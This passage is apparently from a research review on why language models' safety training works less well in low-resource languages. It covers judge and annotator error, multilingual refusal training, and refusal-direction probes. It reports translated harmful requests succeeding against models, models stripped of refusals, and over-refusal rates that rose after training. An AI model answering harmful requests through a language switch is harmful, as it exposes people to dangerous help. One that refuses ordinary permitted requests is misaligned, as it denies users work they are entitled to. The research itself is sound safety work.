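Annotators' knowledge and beliefs also affect their labels. Sabadin and colleagues describe a study by Sap and colleagues (2019) in which people were significantly less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive if they were told its likely dialect. The same review cites RTP-LX, the collection of toxic text in 28 languages, on which models had difficulty with harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions. A direct translation of such text may not be equally offensive in both cultures, so a single English label would be a poor standard for all the translations.

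Annotators may agree that a reply contains harmful details but disagree about how to classify the harm. The two annotators for *ROK-FORTRESS* had a kappa of 0.874 on whether a harmful detail was present, but 0.57 on which of seven kinds of harm a question concerned. The kind of harm affects how much a detail counts towards the risk score, so scores weighted by severity depend more on personal judgement than a simple count of harmful details does.

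Annotators who cannot read the language of a reply often work from an English translation, as they did in the 2023 test of GPT-4 by Yong, Menghini and Bach. Their judgments then depend on the translation program as well as the model. The program can turn a garbled reply into fluent English that looks usable, or turn usable instructions into nonsense. English replies need no translation, so these errors affect only the results for other languages.

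In one example from the report on the joint test, a model's Telugu reply to a question about a person's parents was incomprehensible. The "estimated translation" beside it describes a film star's career in mostly ordinary English sentences. Someone who read only the translation might classify the reply as a false biography and not realise that the model had failed to write comprehensible Telugu.

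#### Six replies in Yoruba

Labelling errors matter most when a result depends on a few replies. In Gaikwad's laptop test, for example, the 24% unsafe rate in Yoruba comes from six of 25 replies. The 95% Wilson interval of 11.5% to 43.4% accounts only for chance in which requests the test included, not for labelling errors.

If two of the six labels were wrong and the judge had missed nothing, the rate would be 16%. If the judge had also missed two harmful replies, the rate would still be 24%. Gaikwad checked the translations by requiring two translation programs to agree, which changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 points, but did no similar check of the judge.

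The combined result has the same weakness. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the 9.3 points between English and the five other languages (p = 0.0013), but a perfectly safe model could give the same result if the judge wrongly flagged about 9% of replies in the other languages and almost none in English. In several other tests, Llama 3.1-8B also did worse in languages other than English, so at least part of the gap is probably real. Native speakers could check the judge by reading the 35 flagged replies and a sample of the rest. For the Yoruba figure alone, they could read all 25 replies, but the interval would remain wide with so few requests.

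## Training experiments: does more data in a language close the gap?

Two possible explanations for a language gap are that the model saw too little ordinary text in the language during pretraining, or too few refusals in it during safety tuning. The second shortage is much easier to fix, since a few thousand examples may be enough. Training experiments change the data and measure the gap again. This gives better evidence than comparing languages, which differ in many ways besides the amount of data.

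### Web text as a predictor

Many studies use a language's share of Common Crawl as a proxy for both shortages. *All Languages Matter* attributed its worst results to scarce pretraining text. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study of the 24 official EU languages, in which attacks on GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 tended to succeed more often in languages with fewer resources.

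A language's share of the data predicts much less than these results suggest. Marx and Dunaiski list the same share for Afrikaans and Kiswahili, 0.0095%, but their scripted conversations turned harmful 69% of the time in Afrikaans and 62% in Kiswahili. Translation quality may explain the difference, since the Afrikaans prompts had an average BLEU score of 0.67 and the Kiswahili prompts 0.52. Afrikaans also resembles Dutch, so models may understand it better than its share implies.

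Results from Neuwinger and colleagues show that the relationship between the amount of text in a language and attack success can be weak. The table gives attack success rates (%) for translated HarmBench requests on three small open models, including the Swiss model Apertus. The first three languages have far more web text than the last three.

| Language | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
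|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 16.6 | 38.6 | 30.7 |
| Polish | 11.4 | 33.0 | 19.5 |
| Japanese | 8.9 | 27.7 | 21.2 |
| Irish | 10.6 | 10.8 | 4.6 |
| Welsh | 9.3 | 4.1 | 10.7 |
| Amharic | 31.8 | 5.8 | 15.3 |

Olmo looks much safer in Welsh than in Korean, probably because its Welsh is too poor for it to give useful answers. These figures therefore do not rule out the pretraining explanation either.

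Even a strong correlation could not separate the effects of the two shortages, because they tend to occur in the same languages and developers seldom disclose which languages their safety data cover. Shen, Tan and colleagues noted in *The Language Barrier* (2024) that Meta did not disclose this for Llama 2.

### Equal safety data in ten languages

Shen and colleagues therefore safety-tuned the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B themselves. They machine-translated an English set of safety examples so that five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu, had the same number of examples. The table gives the percentage of replies that were on topic and the percentage of those that were harmful.

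| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Difference (points) | On topic, high-resource | On topic, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

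The pretrained model was almost equally unsafe in high- and low-resource languages, and the gap appeared only after safety tuning. Since it appeared even when every language had the same number of examples, Shen and colleagues concluded that the cause probably lies in pretraining. A model pretrained on little Igbo text may learn little from refusals in Igbo. Safety training on a single low-resource language did not make the model safer in that language or any other.

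Although the numbers of examples were equal, the translation program was probably much worse in the low-resource languages, so the model may have learned from garbled examples. The reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, was also less accurate in these languages. It picked the better of two replies only 49.4% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 63.3% in high-resource languages.

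Shen and colleagues' most direct test of pretraining does not support their conclusion. They repeated the supervised tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, leaving the difference at 13.2 points.

The harmful rate also leaves out off-topic replies, which were common. For Meta's chat version, multiplying the average harmful rate by the average share of on-topic replies suggests that about 32% of all replies were harmful in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. This reverses the gap under the usual definition of unsafe compliance. The study shows that safety tuning carried over poorly to requests the model could follow, but it doesn't show that users got more harmful help in Hausa than in French.

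### Training in one European language at a time

Two years later, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* compared training languages directly. It started from versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse. It then used preference training, in which the model sees two replies to a request and learns to favour one. Here the favoured reply was always a refusal and the other was a harmful answer. The training data contained 2,889 pairs of replies in each of 12 European languages.

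The table gives attack success rates (%) for the 8B model after training in a single language. The last column averages all 12 test languages.

| Training language | English | Polish | Lithuanian | Latvian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 79.0 | 41.9 | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| English | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| French | 1.1 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 3.4 | 14.7 | 19.6 | 8.1 |
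| Lithuanian | 26.6 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 33.0 | 18.0 | 8.1 | 20.8 |

English examples made the model safer in Latvian than Latvian examples did, and they also worked better than examples in the test language in six of the other ten languages. Meta's ordinary version of the model had a rate of 34.6% in Latvian and 0.6% in English. Training on English data alone produced a much smaller gap, so a lack of Latvian refusals in the training data is unlikely to be the whole reason for the original gap.

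This argument has limits. Removing a model's refusals may leave intact much of what it learned about harm, and English training may only have reconnected that knowledge to refusal. Language models wrote all the examples, and their Latvian may be poor. The test requests also came from the same process as the training requests, which makes transfer easier.

The paper concludes that English-only training is not enough, but this holds mainly for the 70B model. In the six lower-resource languages, that model's average rate was 9.1% after English-only training and 0.8% after training in all 12 languages. The 12-language set was 12 times as large, so the improvement may come from the extra data rather than the extra languages. In the 8B model, English-only training gave a slightly lower average than the 12-language set (2.5% against 3.5%).

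After English-only training, the 8B model replied in the user's own language nearly 40% less often in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Its scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed, but its fluency declined, more so in the lower-resource languages.

Over-refusal is a bigger concern, because every preferred reply in the training data was a refusal. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a published model trained on this data, its attack success rate on MultiJail was 0.0% both in English and in the low-resource group. A very safe model and one that refuses everything would both get this score.

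### Matched harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues included harmless requests in their own training data. A language model takes a harmful English request, replaces the words that make it harmful with a blank, and translates the rest. It then fills the blank in the new language with either harmful or harmless words. In an invented example, the model being trained should refuse "How do I grow ___ at home?" if the blank names an illegal crop and answer if it names tomatoes. The two versions share nearly all their wording, so that model cannot tell them apart by phrasing alone. Some versions mention local groups, places or events, and other models check the results.

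The training requests were based on 2,000 English originals and covered 44 languages. In the first stage, the models trained on a mixture weighted about 10% to refusals, 16% to answers to harmless requests, and the rest to general instructions. The second stage was preference training on pairs of each model's own replies. For Apertus, 91% of these pairs taught it to answer harmless requests instead of refusing them.

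The table gives results (%) on HarmBench requests, which were not in the training data, before and after both stages.

| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, all 60 languages | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 5.5 → 0.9 | 10.3 → 1.4 | 20.8 → 6.2 | 10.3 → 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9 → 0.2 | 15.9 → 2.0 | 6.4 → 5.8 | 4.5 → 5.3 |
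| Olmo-3-7B | 1.3 → 0.3 | 21.5 → 2.9 | 10.3 → 10.1 | 2.7 → 19.8 |

The difference between English and the average fell with training from 4.8 to 0.5 percentage points in Apertus, from 6.0 to 1.8 in Llama and from 20.2 to 2.6 in Olmo. English improved too, so the relative gap did not necessarily shrink. Llama's average rate was 1.6 times its English rate before training and ten times afterwards, although the second ratio is unreliable because the English rate was only 0.2%.

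Apertus improved most convincingly, because its attack success rate and its over-refusal rate both fell. Olmo's attack success rate fell by 18.6 points, but its over-refusal rate outside English rose by 17.1. In Swahili, its attack success rate fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, while its over-refusal rate rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Human raters disputed many of the "harmless" labels, so the true over-refusal rates may be lower, but Olmo seems to have become more likely to refuse Swahili prompts in general. All three models also got worse at maths. Llama's score on a standard set of problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

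#### Languages left out of training

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were not in the training data. The next table compares them with the 43 trained languages other than English. The last two columns show averages for two pairs of African languages, Swahili and Yoruba (trained) and Hausa and Zulu (untrained).

| Model | Trained languages | Untrained languages | Swahili and Yoruba | Hausa and Zulu |
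|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 20.3 → 1.3 | 11.8 → 8.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 18.0 → 1.8 | 18.1 → 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 18.6 → 2.5 | 17.8 → 5.0 |

Attack success fell nearly as far in the untrained languages as in the trained ones. Some untrained languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But attack success against Apertus also fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque, which has no known relatives.

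The results for Hausa and Zulu suggest that training examples in the language itself can still matter. Apertus started out safer in Hausa and Zulu than in Swahili and Yoruba, but ended up much less safe in them. Without Hausa and Zulu, its average over the untrained languages would be 1.4%, close to the 1.1% for the trained ones. The comparison involves only four languages, which may differ in other ways.

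Training did not help everywhere. In Amharic, one of the trained languages, the success rate of attacks on Olmo rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo may have learned enough Amharic from the training to give usable answers, some of them harmful, but Neuwinger and colleagues did not test this.

### English examples with and without translations

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained less than 1% of each model's parameters, choosing those that seemed to take part in refusals in English. The training data were English safety examples and their translations. On AdvBench requests in Swahili, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 48.6% to 1.4%.

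They also tried the English examples alone. The table gives attack success rates (%) averaged over several languages, including English.

| Model and test | Before | English examples only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | 22.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.2 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

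Training on English examples alone did worse than training on English examples plus translations in all four comparisons, though in Gemma the English examples accounted for most of the improvement. The translations also increased the number of training examples, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference, as it may in the European experiment.

Qwen appears to become less safe on MultiJail after English-only training, but its starting rate is doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives starting rates of 28.1% on MultiJail and 14.4% on AdvBench, with the same final rates of 8.3% and 1.8%. If the 28.1% figure is correct, English-only training helped slightly.

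Miao and colleagues also left out one language at a time when training Gemma. On MultiJail, the average rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali, so transfer was again uneven.

### Refusals that judges recognise easily

Training could improve a model's score by making its refusals more uniform. This could have happened in the *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* experiment, because the two models that selected its training pairs also scored the results, with a third model settling disagreements. The trained model therefore learned from refusals that those two models had already approved.

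Suppose that, in some language, 10% of a model's replies are harmful, 40% are clear refusals and 50% are vague or garbled. The judge flags 80% of the harmful replies, 20% of the vague or garbled ones and none of the clear refusals, so the reported unsafe rate is 18%. If training turns every vague or garbled reply into a clear refusal but doesn't change the harmful replies, the reported rate falls to 8%. In English, where the model writes few vague or garbled replies, the reported rate would hardly change, so the gap between the languages would seem to shrink.

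Judge errors of this size are plausible in low-resource languages. Miao and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4o, agreed with Meta's Llama Guard 3 on 97% of replies in English but only 65% in Swahili. Starting attack success rates also vary widely between studies. For Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail in English, Miao and colleagues reported a rate of 14.6%, while Neuwinger and colleagues reported 1.6%.

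Results conflict even on whether one method works. MPO, an earlier method for multilingual safety training, cut Llama's average rate on MultiJail from 34.9% to 6.2% in tests by Miao and colleagues. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a published MPO model, its average outside English was slightly higher than ordinary Llama's (3.9% against 3.3%). The two teams used different judges and sets of languages, and possibly different versions of the MPO model.

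Uniform refusals are unlikely to explain all the gains, though. A stock refusal gives the user nothing harmful, so a low attack success rate after training is believable if the judge classifies refusals correctly. The rate before training is less certain, so the size of the improvement is too. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other judges label 5,000 replies from Apertus and Llama. By both judges' labels, attack success fell after training in both models, by 6.5 to 17.0 points, compared with 8.4 to 13.7 points for the main judge. Agreement between the judges about which replies were harmful was lower after training, but this may be because few harmful replies remained.

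### From a remedy to a cause

If a gap closes after multilingual safety training, that shows training can fix the gap, but it does not show that missing examples caused it. In these experiments, gaps also narrowed in Latvian, Basque and Korean without any new examples in those languages, which is evidence against the simplest version of the missing-data explanation.

Successive versions of one model share the same pretraining, so comparing them gives better evidence about causes. The table uses results from Neuwinger and colleagues for Apertus-8B. The first three columns of figures are for HarmBench, and the last shows the same difference on a second test set.

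| Version of Apertus-8B | English (%) | All languages (%) | Difference (points) | Difference, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's supervised tuning | 11.3 | 10.6 | −0.7 | +2.1 |
| Developer's finished model | 5.5 | 10.3 | +4.8 | +5.5 |
| Pretrained model with supervised tuning in 44 languages | 3.8 | 3.3 | −0.5 | −1.2 |

Attack success on HarmBench halved in English between the developer's supervised version of Apertus and the finished model, but hardly changed on average across the languages. The last part of the developer's tuning therefore seems to have caused most of the gap between English and the other languages. When Neuwinger and colleagues instead tuned the pretrained model on their own data, it ended up about as safe in other languages as in English. Apertus's gap is therefore more likely to come from its developer's tuning than from its pretraining.

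Equal safety data still left a 13-point difference in Llama 2, however. The model may have been too weak in its five low-resource languages to learn from the examples. Most of the 60 languages in the Apertus average are European or widely spoken, and the average could hide the same problem in a few languages. Shortages of safety data and pretraining data could therefore both contribute to the gap, with pretraining mattering most in the languages where a model is weakest.

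Training on more text in a language might make a model less safe. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes an experiment in which training a safe model on harmless text in a new language weakened its refusals. It also reports that copying another model's refusals without removing the ambiguous ones raised attack success by up to 16.6 points. A model may already understand a harmful request without refusing it, as *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests for four African languages.

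To separate the effects of the two shortages properly, researchers would have to pretrain several copies of a model on different amounts of text in a language such as Zulu, then train each copy on either many or few refusals in that language. None of these studies did so. The ALMA comparison came closest to the pretraining part of this experiment, and the extra text did not narrow the gap.

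## Evidence from inside the models

A model that answers a harmful request in some language may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it without refusing. Replies alone rarely show which. The distinction matters because Zhou and colleagues link recognition to pretraining and refusal to safety tuning. Researchers can try to tell these failures apart by measuring a model's internal activity while it reads a request. They measure it before the model writes anything, so the result does not depend on a judge model or on how well the model writes in that language. They need access to the model's parameters, so all the studies below used open-weight models.

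### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, usually thousands, called a hidden state. Requests with something in common tend to have similar hidden states. Researchers find the refusal direction by averaging the hidden states for a set of harmful requests and subtracting the average for a set of harmless ones.

In this invented example, a hidden state has only two numbers. The first mainly reflects harmfulness and the second mainly reflects the language. The last column shows how far each difference extends along the English direction, as a share of the length of the English difference.

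| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | Difference | English signal retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 1) | (6, 1) | (4, 0) | 100% |
| Language B | (2, 5) | (4, 5) | (2, 0) | 50% |
| Language C | (2, 9) | (3, 12) | (1, 3) | 25% |

The directions in English and language B are parallel (cosine similarity 1), but the signal in B is half as strong. In language C, most of the difference lies along directions other than the English one, and the cosine similarity with English is 0.32, where 0 would mean the two directions were at right angles.

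Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number is above 5. It then refuses the average harmful request in English, which scores 6, but answers the average one in language B, which scores 4. The request in B is still easy to tell apart from a harmless one, which scores 2.

Researchers check whether the direction affects behaviour by strengthening or weakening it inside the model and counting refusals. Refusals generally increase when they strengthen it and decrease when they weaken it. But the direction can also reflect other differences between the harmful and harmless requests, such as their topic or style.

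### Parallel directions and weaker separation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages. When they strengthened the English direction in Gemma, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse fell to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

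Harmful and harmless requests were less well separated in other languages than in English, though. The table gives silhouette scores and the percentage of harmful requests that each model did not refuse. A silhouette score is close to 1 if two groups are far apart and close to 0 if they overlap.

| Language | Llama, separation | Llama, not refused (%) | Gemma, separation | Gemma, not refused (%) |
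|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0 | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9 | 0.23 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation is a key reason why models fail to refuse in other languages. Gemma's results fit this well, because it refuses less often in languages with weaker separation. Llama's results do not fit. German has its lowest separation of the five languages, yet Llama refuses almost as reliably in German as in English, while Yoruba has the second-highest separation but by far the fewest refusals. Qwen shows the same exception for Yoruba.

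The refusal figures don't measure unsafe compliance, because a garbled reply also counts as a failure to refuse. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports that native speakers found Llama 3.1-8B understood few requests in Yoruba. The directions may also look more alike than they are, because Wang and colleagues calculated each one after leaving out the harmful requests that the model seemed unlikely to refuse in that language.

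*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the method on the larger Qwen2.5-14B and added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The last column shows the effect of strengthening the English refusal direction.

| Language | Separation | Not refused (%) | Not refused with a stronger signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.36 | 4.9 | |
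| Belarusian | 0.17 | 24.7 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 0.09 | 61.5 | |
| Tajik | 0.07 | 92.0 | 43 |
| Bashkir | 0.05 | 87.9 | 41 |

Here the languages with the weakest separation also have the fewest refusals. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, while the Bashkir direction was at right angles to it in layer 30, where Ivanova took the main measurements. But Bashkir came closest to English in layers 35 to 40, and Tajik in layers 20 to 25. Measuring every language at the same layer can therefore make a signal look weaker than it is. Translation may also contribute to the pattern. Ivanova checked Google's translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

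### Eighteen languages in four tiers

The harmful requests in these studies came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the models could have separated them partly by topic. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) reduced this problem in *Minionese* by pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless version in nearly the same words. They machine-translated the pairs and grouped 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

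For each language, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using only the model's hidden states. They evaluated it by AUC, the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the top three tiers, the AUC was at least 0.85 in all three models. It fell in the fourth tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance in the later layers.

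Refusals declined earlier. Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the first tier and more than 70% in the third and fourth. In the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), the models therefore often failed to refuse requests whose hidden states still differed clearly from those of harmless ones. However, a probe trained on Turkish can pick up any pattern that distinguishes the two requests in a pair, including individual words, even if the model doesn't use that pattern to decide whether to refuse.

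Signal strength along the main refusal direction is more informative. The difference between harmful and harmless requests in other languages averaged 62% of the English difference in Aya, 55% in Qwen and 27% in Llama. The difference was near zero in the fourth tier and in Swahili. These averages may be too high, because Ifebi and colleagues chose the direction partly for how well it worked outside English. This direction was the only one that carried over well between languages. That finding is about activity within each model, unlike the single safety factor that Zhang and colleagues found in the behaviour of many models.

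The study concludes that in the third tier, the harm signal is usually present but too weak to trigger a refusal, and that in the lowest-resource languages the signal breaks down. The evidence does not clearly separate these two failures, because the study classified most languages and layers as "mixed", meaning that both the harm signal and the refusal signal were weak.

Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the patterns their probes had learned in English and in other languages. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees in the first tier and 85 to 90 in the fourth. Wang and colleagues had found nearly parallel directions in some of the first-tier languages. The results may disagree because of the methods used, since a probe fitted to a few hundred pairs is more sensitive to noise than a difference between two averages. Comparing two English probes trained on different requests would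 show how much of the angle is noise.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports the lowest estimates of the retained signal. Native speakers corrected its machine translations of harmful requests into four African languages. The table gives the percentage of the English signal retained in layer 16, calculated as in the two-number example. A negative figure means harmful requests moved in the opposite direction from the English ones.

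| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the 12 figures are below 10%. When native speakers also adapted the requests to local culture, no figure changed by more than 3.2 points. The paper suggests that the models represent the harmful concepts but do not connect them to refusal. Its evidence is a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 between the direction for the translated requests and the direction for the adapted requests in the same language. This does not show that the models treated either version as equivalent to the English. Both directions also start from the same harmless average, which makes them more alike.

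The harmless requests came from different sources in different languages, which is a larger problem. The English ones came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a set of parallel English and Twi texts, and the rest from general instruction datasets. Any difference in style between the harmful and harmless English requests becomes part of the English signal, and there is no reason to expect the same difference in Twi. The retained share could therefore be low even if the models recognised harm equally well in both languages. Using layer 16 for every language may have lowered it further.

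#### Counting refusal phrases

The same study calculated how likely each model was to begin its reply with one of several standard refusal phrases. The average was about 1%, and the paper concludes that the models fail to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. That does not follow, because a model can refuse without using any of those phrases. If a model always refused but chose evenly among 200 wordings, a list containing two of them would have a combined probability of only 1%. The paper reports no English figure for comparison.

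In one of the paper's examples, Llama answered a Swahili request for help with a fake bank account by writing that it could not open bank accounts. The evaluator labelled this answer cautious, but it does not begin with *samahani* ("sorry"), which the paper gives as an example of a Swahili refusal phrase.

The average was 3.6% in Hausa, where the models retained almost none of the English signal, and 0.2% in Swahili, where Llama retained the most. The choice of phrases may explain this pattern, since the Hausa example, *ba zan iya* ("I cannot"), would fit more kinds of refusal than an apology would. The measure can be used to compare two versions of a request in one language, but it is a poor guide to how often the models refuse.

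### Harm recognised but not refused

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) used more comparable requests in 23 languages, with the harmless ones translated from a single source. Their tests included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili and Amharic, which allows a partial comparison with the African study.

They calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages and measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests in other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all. The near-zero figures for Swahili and Amharic therefore probably do not mean that the models had no information about harm in those languages. As in language B in the example, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages but remained distinguishable from harmless ones.

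A judge model labelled as refusals 87.9% of the models' replies to harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. By the same labels, Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili and Qwen 22.9%, which is further evidence that the phrase count missed many refusals. The judge's labels matched people's on 92.5% of the 600 replies checked, but it tended to count too many refusals.

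Aziz and colleagues then tested whether the models could make better use of the information they already had. They trained a small classifier on hidden states from the high-resource languages and adjusted its cut-off with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. When the classifier judged a request harmful, they strengthened the signal while the model wrote its reply. Without changing the models' parameters, this raised refusals of harmful requests in the six languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, and over-refusal only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

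So few examples could hardly have taught the models what counts as harmful in Khmer or Sinhala. The models must already have had much of the necessary information, which may also help to explain why Miao and colleagues could improve refusals by training less than 1% of a model's parameters. The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that the model still did not refuse. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of such requests, but the model did not refuse them even with the stronger signal.

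### Where the gap arises in Sarvam-30B

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for where in the network languages diverge. They studied Sarvam-30B, an Indian open-weight model, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, using 100 harmful requests with matched harmless versions. The model has 19 layers, and most of them send each token through a few of 128 small sub-networks called experts.

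In the model's hidden states, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was almost at right angles to the direction that separates refusals from answers. Recognising harm and writing a refusal therefore appear to be largely separate processes in this model.

In the middle of the network, the harm direction was similar across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. By the final layer, the processing had diverged. In the middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most strongly associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In the final layer, at most two were. The same pattern appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

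Kompella and Mahajan's measurements suggest that part of the safety gap arises before the model produces its reply, although they conclude that the gap arises during that stage and is not a failure to detect harm. The harm signal in the middle layer had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. The cosine between the English and Indian-language signals was 0.90, so the Indian-language signals were only about 53% to 60% as strong as the English one along the English direction.

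Strengthening the harm signal in a middle layer during the reply also made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. The later layers can therefore produce refusals in these languages if the earlier signal is strong enough. The divergence between experts may still contribute, but the study shows only that it occurs alongside the gap. Sarvam's developer built it for Indian languages, so a model trained on little Twi may process Twi much less like English in its middle layers.

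### From a weaker signal to its cause

A judge's errors cannot weaken the signal in the hidden states, so these results support a real difference in how the models process requests in different languages. But translation can weaken it, because a request softened by the translator should produce a weaker harm signal even in a model that treats all languages equally. When Wang and colleagues translated their requests back into English, the average similarity to the originals was 72 out of 100 for Yoruba and 82 to 91 for the ten other languages they checked. The African study had better translations but poorly matched harmless requests, so a stronger test would combine its native-speaker corrections with the matched pairs from *Minionese*.

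Most of the models in these studies have 7 to 14 billion parameters and date from 2024. The studies don't show whether the leading closed models have equally strong signals in every language, or weaker signals in some languages that are still strong enough to trigger a refusal. The developers of those closed models could use the same methods to find out.

Researchers also cannot tell from a weak signal which stage of training caused it. More pretraining text in a language could give a model a clearer concept of harm, but safety tuning could also strengthen the signal by teaching the model to respond to it. When a model recognises harm but does not refuse, pretraining may be partly responsible, because it affects how strong the signal is before tuning begins.

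Measuring the signal in one model before and after safety tuning would help separate these effects. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* included AfriqueQwen-8B, a model with extra pretraining on African languages and no safety tuning, but used it only for visual comparisons. The versions of Apertus that Neuwinger and colleagues compared would suit this measurement better.
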